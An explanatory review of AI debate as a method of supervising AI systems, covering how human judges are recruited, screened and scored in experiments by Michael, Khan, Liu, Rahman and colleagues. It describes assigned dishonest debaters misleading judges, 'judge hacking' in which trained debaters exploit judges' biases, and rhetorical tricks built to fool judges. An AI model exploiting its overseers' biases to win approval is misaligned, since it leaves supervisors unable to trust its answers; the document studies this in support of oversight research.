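# Selecting and Training Human Judges for AI Debate Experiments

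## What a debate judge does, and what researchers set out to learn about judges

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer, or even check, without help. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. They started from a limit on the usual ways of teaching a machine what people want. People can demonstrate easy tasks, and they can judge attempts at harder ones that they may be unable to demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for people to notice. A second AI system that looks for flaws could help, if someone can check the flaws it reports.

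AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the judge to distinguish these methods from the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which someone outside the argument decides the outcome.

### The rules, and why the verdict matters

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge names one winner, and the other debater loses. Irving and colleagues give the example of a person choosing a vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska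 debater can't rebut this, Bali wins. Because a debater raises the passport problem, the judge can weigh it without having to think of it first.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies should expect to be caught, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as persuasively as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, so it could be true for some questions and judges but not others.

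Their theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts is false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. More generally, a judge restricted to "polynomial time" (roughly, work that stays manageable as problems grow) could settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching perfect debaters. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it runs. If the same judge checked one proposed answer with no opponent to attack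 it, it could settle only problems in the class NP, whose answers come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. Human judges sometimes get the small final step wrong, whereas the judge in the theorem is an algorithm that never does.

Such slips matter because debate is a way of training AI systems. The two debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, as Go programs do, and training pushes the model towards whatever wins. Truth is rewarded only if judges favour it. The debaters learn whatever judges favour, whether that is careful quotation or a confident tone. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. That model would copy the judges' habits, including the bad ones, and apply them to more debates than any human panel could judge. *Humans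 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for debaters exploiting a judge's biases. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate, but the judges have already influenced it by then.

A judge also needs a rule for picking the winner. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding the debater who said the most useful true thing. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission, and to treat one exposed flaw as enough to defeat an argument, even if the same debater made other, more moving points. They suspected that people would find this last rule unintuitive.

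### One question, judged twice

Researchers who test debate with people usually change the game so that they know the correct answer. The 2018 rules let debaters choose their own answers, and even choose the same one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) instead assigned the correct answer to one debater, called the honest debater, and an incorrect answer to the other, called the dishonest debater. They took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Only the debaters read the text. In the example that follows, the judge and both debaters were people.

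The story is "The Cool War", a science-fiction spy farce. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge starts by giving each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation, and the software highlights quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine. Debater A, who has the correct answer, quotes a passage in which two Cuban agents, arrested with a cache of arms, complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. Debater B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge moves to 70% for B, mistakenly thinking that A's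 evidence never mentioned arms, and questions both sides.

In the second round, A shows that the fat little Russian is Pashkov by citing a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. B quotes more of the sales talk. The judge admits the earlier mistake, moves to 60% for A and asks how the framing worked. A replies that the conversation B quoted happens earlier in the story, and quotes a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he had stolen from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car. B quotes more about the arms sale without answering A's point. The judge notes that B has contested none of A's evidence, moves to 99% for A and ends the debate, having reached the right answer.

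This debate was interactive because the judge could question the debaters. In a static debate, the judge only reads the transcript, as the human judges did in Carro and colleagues' study.

Michael and colleagues also ran the same question as a consultancy, their comparison protocol, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so the judge sees as much text per round as in a debate. In this session the consultant had to argue for B, the wrong answer. Over eleven speeches the judge asked for fuller quotations, a summary of the plot, the opening and closing lines of the story, and whatever evidence a dishonest debater would use to defend A. In reply to the last request, the consultant mentioned the arrest of the Cubans, called the case for A a tough sell and moved on. Neither of them mentioned the invoice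 in the stolen car. The judge stayed at or near 50% for most of the session and finally voted 60% for B, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

Michael and colleagues say they cherry-picked these two transcripts, which illustrate how a rival debater can matter but not how often one does. Across their experiment, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the text hidden from judges and used language models as debaters.

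Consultancy is meant to imitate the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots. In this method, people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards high ratings, so raters who cannot tell true from false will reward answers that merely sound true. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. Part of debate's lead may therefore come from the weak baseline, which is a good reason to also measure how judges do with no help.

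### Scoring a judge

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final choice is correct. With two possible answers, random guessing gives 50% on average. Unaided accuracy is what the same kind of judge achieves without a debate or adviser. If experimenters don't measure it, a high score after the debate may only mean that the judges already knew the answer. Asking about fictional texts that the judges can't see nearly removes this problem. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. For questions about the real world, experimenters can have judges answer some questions without a debate or, as Carro and colleagues did, ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

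The expertise gap is the difference in knowledge or skill between debaters and judge. Debate is meant for AI systems that reason better than their supervisors. Few such systems existed in 2018, so Irving and colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by hiding information from the judge. The stories that Michael and colleagues used averaged 27,700 characters, and one round of debate could reveal at most 1.8% of that. Carro and colleagues hid nothing and relied on the gap between a strong language model and laypeople on unfamiliar scientific topics. Results from one kind of gap may not carry over to the other. A quotation can supply hidden text, but it helps less when the judge cannot follow the argument, and Michael and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to differences in reasoning skill.

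Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right at that confidence. A judge who reports 90% confidence on twenty questions but gets only fifteen right (75%) is overconfident by 15 points. To calculate expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, researchers group judgments into bands of confidence (Michael and colleagues used bands ten points wide) and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by the number of judgments in it. Good calibration alone does not make a good judge, because someone who answers 50% to every two-answer question can be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify the correct answers.

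Scoring rules reward both accuracy and calibration. Here, *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer.

The quadratic score, or Brier score, is (1 − *p*)², and lower is better. A judge who put 80% on the correct answer scores 0.2² = 0.04. Had the other answer been correct, *p* would have been 20% and the score 0.8² = 0.64. (Some authors add the same term for the other answer, which doubles every score.)

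The logarithmic score is log₂ *p*. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The same judge scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong.

| Probability on the correct answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (the "Cool War" debate) | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | −0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 0.40 (the "Cool War" consultancy) | 0.36 | −1.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −6.64 |

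Both are proper scoring rules, which means that judges get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a judge is 70% sure of an answer, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Under the logarithmic rule, the same exaggeration lowers the expected score from −0.88 to −1.10. Michael and colleagues prove more generally that, under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss from misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and report. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical.

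The Brier score penalizes a confident mistake by at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, and a judge who gives the correct answer a probability of zero loses infinitely many points. Michael and colleagues chose the logarithmic rule and subtracted 0.05 each time the judge continued the debate. Without a penalty for continuing, a patient judge could keep going until the debaters had quoted the whole story, which would eliminate the expertise gap.

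### The questions Irving and Askell asked

The one formal experiment reported in the 2018 proposal used an AI judge, an image classifier that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Irving and colleagues tried human judges only informally, on a prototype website where two players argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each player could reveal a single pixel, and the honest player usually won. The proposal also listed ways in which a human judge might fail. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They might also misread technical statements, or lose track of a long debate even if they could check every step.

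In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell turned these worries into a research programme. In the accompanying announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists to work on the programme full time.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed studying judges with two people as the debaters, ideally experts in some field, and a layperson as the judge. This turns debate into a social science experiment with no machine learning. They expected the lessons to outlast any particular training method: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They also thought the task easier in one respect than ordinary social science, which tries to describe people as they are. Because the aim here is to get good judgments, researchers can train the judges, or drop the poor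 ones if doing so does not introduce too much bias.

People who stand in for AI debaters can be bad at lying. They may hesitate, their voices may change, or they may lack practice, so the honest debater can win for reasons that would not apply to an AI system. Irving and Askell therefore ask whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Experiments with randomly chosen debaters cannot answer this, because debaters with more practice might learn to lie successfully.

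They guessed that debate works as an amplifier. It would improve the answers of a biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater exposes the bias, but a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed would attract debaters who confirm it. If so, there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. Askell called this the "positive amplification threshold" in a 2018 talk at EA Global London and described it as speculative. The 2019 article adds that the region between help and harm could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

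The model for the research was forecasting. Psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Practice improved their skill, and for forecasters in general a brief training in probability still helped a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They listed seven questions:

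1. How skilled are people as judges by default? If the judge is a random person with no training, debaters may learn to use whatever fallacies convince that person.
2. Can researchers distinguish good judges from bad ones? They could compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of experts. Ideally the filter would need no answer key in use, though testing it requires one.
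3. Does judging ability generalise across domains? Expertise often does not, but the ability to evaluate arguments might. If it fails to transfer, there is little reason to trust judges on new questions that have no answer key.
4. Can training make people better judges? The candidates include practice, peer review, debiasing, argument mapping (formal training in laying out how an argument fits together) and tournaments.
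5. Which questions do people answer well? Rephrasing a probability as a frequency, for instance, may reduce known biases.
6. Which restrictions on debaters make a debate easier to judge? Calm factual statements might help, although Irving and Askell allow that emotional ones could turn out better.
7. Do judges do better together? A majority vote can turn weakly good judgment into strong judgment, and it can equally make weakly bad judgment worse.

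Testing any of this takes questions that meet conflicting requirements. The experimenter must know the true answer while the judge does not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and the full argument must be too long to fit into the debate, but the judge still needs some facts to check. Experts who know enough to debate an interesting question may also be poor at defending a false answer to it.

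That last difficulty affects what an experiment can reveal about judges, because a judge who catches clumsy liars may still fail against skilled ones. Irving and Askell conclude that researchers have to train debaters before measuring judges, and may have to find or train debaters again if the task changes. OpenAI's later debates on physics questions and the New York University experiments with QuALITY stories both used human debaters in this way.

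## How judges have been recruited and screened

Most of the evidence on human judges comes from two experiments with QuALITY stories, one at New York University (NYU) in 2023 and the other led from University College London and published in 2024. Their main results rest on 1,366 judgments by only 40 people. The two teams recruited their judges in very different ways, and only the London team tested its judges before relying on them.

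### Debaters who took turns as judges

Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest human debaters they could get, so they advertised to NYU's competitive debate team. Nineteen people both debated and judged. All were NYU employees during the experiment, and none had to pass a test of judging skill. Twelve were undergraduates on the debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were among the paper's seven authors, and three of those had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

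A judge who sometimes has to defend false answers probably knows the tricks better than an outsider would. The group also developed its own habits. Judges usually ruled strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although the instructions did not tell them to punish lies heavily. The results come from a small group of people who had learned what to expect from each other.

The team took precautions against information leaking among participants. Usually two or three people read and debated each story, and each of the others judged no more than one question about it. Participants could not see who else was in a debate until they had filled in a feedback form afterwards. The software showed the judge both debaters' speeches together, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs. Everyone earned an hourly wage that did not depend on results, and leaderboards ranked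 participants by their average score in each role.

The team collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, argued in place of people in some of them.

| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

The gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally good). The team found no difference between the protocols when GPT-4 argued. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a human did. The team estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy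 in practice, because debaters who had read the stories sometimes thought the official answer was wrong or arguable.

The four conditions did not all start at the same time. Human debates began in February, but the team didn't devise the consultancy baseline until June or add GPT-4 to its software until July. Meanwhile, people joined and left, and some worked much faster than others. So the comparison of 84% with 74% is partly a comparison of different judges at different times. To check how much this mattered, Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each judge a separate skill level. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.0487, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

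That model adjusts for differences between judges but not for when they judged. By the summer, the longer-serving participants had judged many debates and were still getting used to consultancy, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is. But months of practice with these stories and colleagues may have helped them in both protocols. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

### Thirty annotators, cut to twenty-one

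For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues recruited judges through Pareto, a platform that finds workers through referrals. They asked for fluent English speakers with strong general reasoning skills, and relied on Pareto's referrals and vetting to establish both. They hired 30 people at $35 an hour, gave them a week of practice and a week of screening, and kept 21. Unlike the NYU participants, these recruits only judged. Every judge worked under all the experimental conditions, which ran at the same time.

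The 21 judges then did five weeks of smaller experiments while the team adjusted its prompts and models. They made 2,362 judgments in this phase, an average of more than 100 each, so the judges were experienced by the time of the main test. The whole study took over a thousand hours of annotators' time, or more than $35,000 at $35 an hour.

For the main test, each judge received 47 new questions to answer over four weeks. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They wrote sixteen drafts of each argument, and an AI model picked the most persuasive. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words of argument in total, whether one model argued or two. Debate and consultancy each had a static and an interactive version, and the software varied which questions each judge saw under each protocol. Judges did not learn whether their answers were right.

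The test phase yielded 953 judgments. Judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Unaided accuracy was 60%. Debate's lead over consultancy was significant in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions.

Khan and colleagues measured unaided accuracy on a separate batch of 24 questions, with 480 judgments, because people cannot come fresh to a question about a story once they have answered it. The 28-point difference between 60% and 88% therefore includes any difference in difficulty between the two batches. Difficulty is unlikely to account for much of the gap, since accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the batches that the team tried with GPT-4 models.

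A drawback of using a small standing panel is that the judges need fresh questions. Khan and colleagues used each story only once so that judges couldn't carry over what they had learned about the plot. After filtering QuALITY for hard, unambiguous questions, they had just 200 left for all their experiments with people.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

In the screening week, each of the 30 recruits judged 24 hard questions, six under each protocol, without seeing the correct answers. The team then measured agreement, meaning how closely a person's answers matched the group's consensus. Recruits also had to explain every verdict in writing, and the team graded each person's set of explanations as high, medium or low for the quality of the writing. The team dropped everyone in the bottom quarter on agreement and everyone with a low grade for explanations. A quarter of 30 is seven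 or eight people, so the explanation grade can have removed only one or two more.

Khan and colleagues had the answer key but chose not to use it to select judges. An experimenter who selects judges by their accuracy on hard questions uses information that a real supervisor would lack, and may end up with a better panel than anyone could assemble in practice.

After selecting the judges, the team checked the recruits' answers against the answer key. Ranking the recruits by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by agreement, although the team does not report a correlation coefficient. This partly answers Irving and Askell's question about filtering judges without an answer key.

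Suppose a judge is right with probability *a*, and the majority of the other judges is right with probability *c*. With two possible answers, the judge agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the other judges' mistakes, this happens with probability *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). The table uses this formula to compare a strong judge with a weaker one.

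| How often the majority is right | Agreement of a judge who is right 90% of the time | Agreement of a judge who is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 42% |

When the majority is nearly always right, ranking judges by how often they agree with it gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. When the majority is right half the time, agreement provides no information about accuracy. When it is right less often than that, less accurate judges score higher, and screening by agreement removes the judges it should keep.

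Khan and colleagues' experiment very probably belongs in the top row. When they pooled several judges' verdicts on the same test question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. So the two rankings match mostly because the majority was right about these stories. The match does not show that agreement would work on questions where nobody knows whether the majority is right, which are the questions where a supervisor would need it.

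The majority is wrong when most judges make the same error, which can happen even with ordinary material. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. In the two stories where the side accusing the real culprit spoke second, only 41% of judges named the culprit. Screening judges by agreement on those two stories would have tended to favour people who accused an innocent suspect.

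A shared error can distort the screening even if the majority is right overall. If a misleading detail fools most recruits on four of the 24 questions, a recruit who sees through it every time loses four points of agreement, as many as one who gets four easy questions wrong. The recruits who remain will then be more likely to make the same mistakes. A vote among them will correct fewer errors, since voting only helps when people go wrong on different questions. This is a particular problem when debate is used for training, because an argument that exploits a weakness the whole panel shares wins far more often than one that fools a single member.

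Luck also affects a recruit's measured rate of agreement. If the true rate is 80%, the rate measured on 24 questions has a standard error of about 8 points. The software also generated a new transcript for each judge, so two people who disagreed about a question may have read different arguments, such as a debate and a consultant defending the wrong answer. A decent judge could rank in the bottom quarter because a few consultants were unusually persuasive.

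The grade for explanations does not obviously make up for these weaknesses, because someone can clearly explain a wrong decision, including one the majority also got wrong. Khan and colleagues found that the grades and the agreement scores ranked people in much the same way, so the grades added little new information.

Another option is to select judges by their accuracy on easier questions, whose answers a real supervisor would know. Recruits had already produced such data in the practice week, when they answered 24 easy questions about magazine articles and then saw the correct answers. This method is also a gamble, because people who do well on easy questions may not do well on hard ones. A cautious experimenter might use both methods and look closely at anyone who passes one and fails the other.

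It is also unclear how much the screening affected accuracy. The nine people who left did not take part in the main test, so there is no accuracy figure for an unscreened panel on the same debates. The 88% figure comes from judges who had passed a platform's vetting and a test of agreement and had worked for several weeks, so it is a poor guide to how well people judge by default.

### Crowd workers

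More recent experiments have used more judges and asked less of each. Liu and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They admitted only fluent English speakers with a 100% approval rate, meaning that researchers had accepted all their rated work on the site. Each participant judged one debate for $4.50, equivalent to $18 an hour, plus 50 cents if they named the real culprit.

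Of the 400 people who finished, the team excluded 31 who had failed a question about the story or had read the debate at more than 400 words a minute, leaving 369 judges. The software had already made rushing difficult by keeping each speech on the screen for a minimum time before showing the next.

An approval rate shows that a person completes tasks acceptably, and a story check shows that the person took in what the debaters said. Careful readers who reach the wrong verdict pass both, so these filters will not find Irving and Askell's "superjudges". But because they ignore the verdict, they do not favour people who think like the majority, as selecting for agreement does, and errors that attentive readers share stay visible in the results.

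Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also used Prolific, but they selected judges by opinion because they wanted to know how existing beliefs affected the outcome of debates about factual COVID-19 claims. Screening, which included surveys of belief, narrowed a pool of 650 candidates to 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. They then filtered the completed sessions for quality, which left 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The even split is useful for comparing the two groups, but the panel's overall accuracy is not an estimate for the general public.

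Carro and colleagues also balanced their judges by initial belief. Each of their 507 non-experts judged only one debate, so no debate could influence a judge's view of the next. This design also rules out the kind of screening that Khan and colleagues did, because a single verdict is almost no evidence of a judge's skill.

### Comparing the routes

The table sets the debate team and the vetted annotators beside the two groups from Prolific. Judgments per person are averages.

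| Study | Source of judges | Basis of selection | Judges | Judgments per person | Accuracy in debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | University debate team and research team | Mostly experience of competitive debate; no screening | 19 | About 22 | 84% with human debaters, 78% with GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues | Referral platform | Platform's vetting, then agreement and quality of explanations | 21 of 30 | About 45 | 88% |
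| Rahman and colleagues | Prolific | Beliefs about COVID-19, then quality of completed sessions | 68 of 650 | About 13 | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues | Prolific | Approval rate and English, then story check and reading speed | 369 of 400 | 1 | 63% on two stories, 41% on the other two |

Almost everything else changed along with the judges, so the figures in the last column don't support a ranking with vetted annotators at the top and crowd workers at the bottom.

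Judges' accuracy also depends on the debaters. At NYU, much the same pool of judges was six points less accurate in debates between copies of GPT-4 than in debates between people, though the team could not rule out chance as the explanation. Khan and colleagues' panel also did worse when the team replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1. Changing the debaters may therefore shift accuracy by as much as the four-point gap between the debate team's 84% and the annotators' 88%. That gap is also within the margin of error, which is about six points either way for 154 sessions at 84%.

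The procedures differed too. NYU judges decided when to stop, whereas Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds. NYU judges learned after every session whether they had been right, whereas the annotators got no such feedback after their practice week. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered accuracy by a few points, and readers can't separate their effects from that of recruitment using the published figures.

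The gap between the QuALITY experiments and the Prolific ones is larger, but their tasks also differ more. QuALITY judges start without an opinion and can rely on verified quotations. Rahman and colleagues' judges assessed medical claims on which they already held views. Liu and colleagues set out to mislead people. All but four of their 68 debates contained a rhetorical trick on one side, and they kept a trick only if it changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Low accuracy in such debates is weak evidence about the quality of Prolific workers.

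Michael and colleagues similarly warn that their accuracy figures are not comparable with those from earlier experiments on the same dataset. In the earlier experiments, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and the method of choosing questions was slightly different.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the same team sets the task for both protocols. Debate beat consultancy by about ten points among the NYU debaters (with people arguing), the vetted annotators, and Rahman and colleagues' crowd workers. This is some evidence that debate's advantage does not depend on having expert arguers as judges. But the similarity of the three gaps may be partly coincidence, because debate showed no advantage among the NYU judges when GPT-4 did the arguing.

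None of these four teams gave the same debates to judges from several sources, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of recruitment. Static debates would make this comparison fairly easy, since any number of judges can read the same transcript.

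## How much judges differ in skill

Judges on a single panel work under the same rules, so their scores are easier to compare than the averages of different studies. In the NYU experiment by Michael and colleagues, two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. Everyone in the top half of the panel was right at least 90% of the time. Since the whole panel was right in 84% of human debates, the other 17 judges must have been right in about 79% of theirs. If that gap reflects skill, it would be useful to know who the top two judges are and how to find more like them.

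### How much of this is luck

Nineteen people judged 154 human debates, an average of eight each. Someone who is right 84% of the time has a 25% chance of judging all eight correctly. If 19 judges all had that accuracy and each judged eight debates, four or five of them would, on average, have perfect records by luck.

The top two judges decided more debates than average, so luck is a weaker explanation for their perfect record. At 84% accuracy, the chance of 36 correct verdicts in a row is about 0.2%. If both judges have the same true accuracy *p*, setting *p*³⁶ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 92%, well above the panel's average.

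This calculation assumes the two judges were chosen before the experiment began, but they were singled out because of their scores, and the best scores in any group are partly due to luck. Nineteen judges make 171 possible pairs, and dividing the 5% by 171 to correct for this lowers the bound to 80%, below the panel's average. This correction is too strict, because the pairs overlap and most of them did not judge enough debates to produce such a record. The two judges are probably better than average, but 36 debates are too few to show by how much.

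Luck could also explain much of the top half's performance. A judge with a true accuracy of 84% who sees ten debates has a 51% chance of getting at least nine right. If the same judge sees only eight debates, they must get all of them right to score at least 90%, and they have a 25% chance of doing so. So in a panel of equally skilled judges, between a quarter and a half could easily score 90% or more.

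The best judges might also have had easier questions. Michael and colleagues checked whether verdicts on the same story or question resembled each other more than verdicts in general, and found little sign that they did. But the check is weak, because there were fewer than two human debates per question on average.

### Estimating the real spread

A better approach is to estimate how widely true skill varies across the whole panel, without taking any one person's score at face value. The statistical model that Michael and colleagues used to compare debate with consultancy also does this. It works in log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For judge *j* in setting *s* (human debate, say, or consultancy with GPT-4), the model is:

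log-odds of a correct verdict = β₀ + βₛ + uⱼ + uₛⱼ

Here, β₀ is the level of an average judge in human debates, and βₛ is how much easier or harder another setting is. The term uⱼ is the judge's general skill, and uₛⱼ is the judge's extra strength or weakness in that setting. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because the β terms are fixed numbers, while the *u* terms vary from judge to judge like random draws from bell curves. The variances of those curves measure how much judges differ.

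Michael and colleagues estimated β₀ at 1.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁸) = 86%. They estimated the variance of general skill at 0.2, so the standard deviation is √0.2 = 0.45. A judge one standard deviation below average has log-odds of 1.35, or 79% accuracy, and one a standard deviation above average has log-odds of 2.25, or 90% accuracy. About two-thirds of judges should fall between these two accuracies.

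The table repeats the arithmetic for the other settings. It adds the two variances, which is correct if a judge's general skill and setting-specific skill are independent.

| Setting | Sessions | βₛ | Setting-specific variance | Accuracy one standard deviation below average | Accuracy of average judge | Accuracy one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 0 | 0 | 79% | 86% | 90% |
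| Human consultancy | 96 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 0 | 2.8 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The typical judge's accuracy is sometimes higher than the panel's overall accuracy, which was 80% in GPT-4 consultancy. This happens because weak judges score further below the typical judge than strong judges score above.

These estimates make the top two judges look less remarkable. If skill in human debate varies as the model implies, the most likely true accuracy of a judge who gets 18 out of 18 is about 90%. That is four points above the average of 86%; the increase is small because luck has a large effect on short records. In scores from eight debates, luck has a standard deviation of about 13 points and true accuracy has one of about 5.5, so only about a sixth of the variance would reflect real differences between judges.

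The variances are very uncertain, and Michael and colleagues give no margins of error for them. Even if every judge had judged an unlimited number of debates, an estimated variance of 0.2 from a sample of 19 people would have a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.44. Most judges would score between 81% and 89% if the variance were 0.11, and between 76% and 92% if it were 0.44. The judges had only eight debates each, so the true uncertainty must be much larger. The data could fit judges who barely differ in skill, or a few who are far better than the rest.

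### Whether debate narrows the differences

In the NYU estimates, judges differ least in human debates. This may be because a judge facing a lone consultant has to work out what the consultant is hiding and ask for it, which some people do better than others. In a debate, the rival does most of that work, so a judge who questions poorly is at less of a disadvantage. Judges also told Michael and colleagues that human consultancies felt considerably harder.

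However, the NYU model can't really test this idea. It uses human debate as the reference setting and fixes the setting-specific variance there at zero, so judges in every other setting must appear to vary at least as much. In the table, judges also appear to differ more in GPT-4 debates than in human consultancies, so the pattern isn't a simple split between debate and consultancy.

The most striking figure, the variance of 2.8 for GPT-4 consultancy, comes from just 76 sessions, an average of four per judge if all 19 took part. Judges were also still learning how to handle GPT-4 when Michael and colleagues collected those sessions. Some may have discovered sooner than others that it argued badly for false answers, a difference in experience that might disappear after a few more weeks of practice.

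Better evidence comes from the 21 annotators in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, who each judged about the same number of questions under every protocol. Khan and colleagues plotted each annotator's accuracy but did not print the individual figures. Accuracy and Brier scores varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. The extra variation came from sessions with dishonest consultants. When the consultant was honest, judges differed about as much as in debates. This fits the explanation that some people are better than others at getting evidence out of a reluctant source.

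Part of the difference would appear even if debate had no such effect. Each annotator judged roughly 23 debates and 23 consultancies in the main test. At the panel's average accuracies, chance alone would give a judge's score a standard deviation of about 7 points in debate and 9 in consultancy. Scores against dishonest consultants come from about half as many sessions. If a judge's true accuracy there were 65%, chance would give the score a standard deviation of 14 points.

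Judges' scores are also closer together when average accuracy is high. If a panel had the NYU variance of 0.2 and an average accuracy of 88%, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, judges within one standard deviation of the average would score between 82% and 92%. If the average were 78%, as in their consultancies, the same judges would score between 69% and 85%. The gap in accuracy would grow from 10 points to 15, even though the spread of underlying skill is identical.

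That narrowing is still useful to an experimenter, whatever its cause, because the choice of judge matters less when nearly everyone does well. But neither experiment shows convincingly that debate reduces differences in the underlying ability to judge. Large differences were also less likely to appear in the screened panel, because Khan and colleagues had already dropped the nine recruits who seemed weakest.

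### How much screening can gain

A hypothetical example based on the NYU estimates shows roughly what such screening achieves. Suppose that recruits' true accuracies average 85%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the spread estimated for human debate. An experimenter gives each recruit 24 questions, scores the answers against a key and keeps the top-scoring 70% of recruits.

1. On 24 questions, luck has a standard deviation of about 7.3 points. Combined with the real differences, this gives recruits' scores a standard deviation of about 9.1 points.
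2. The best 70% of scorers average about half a standard deviation above the whole group, which is a lead of 4.5 points on the test.
3. Real differences account for only 36% of the variance in scores. The rest of the lead is luck and will not recur, so the selected judges will be about 1.6 points more accurate in later debates.

A longer test would help a little. Even with unlimited questions, which would reveal each recruit's true accuracy, keeping the best 70% would gain only 2.7 points. Keeping only the best tenth on the 24-question test would help more, adding between four and five points, but the experimenter would have to test ten people for every judge hired.

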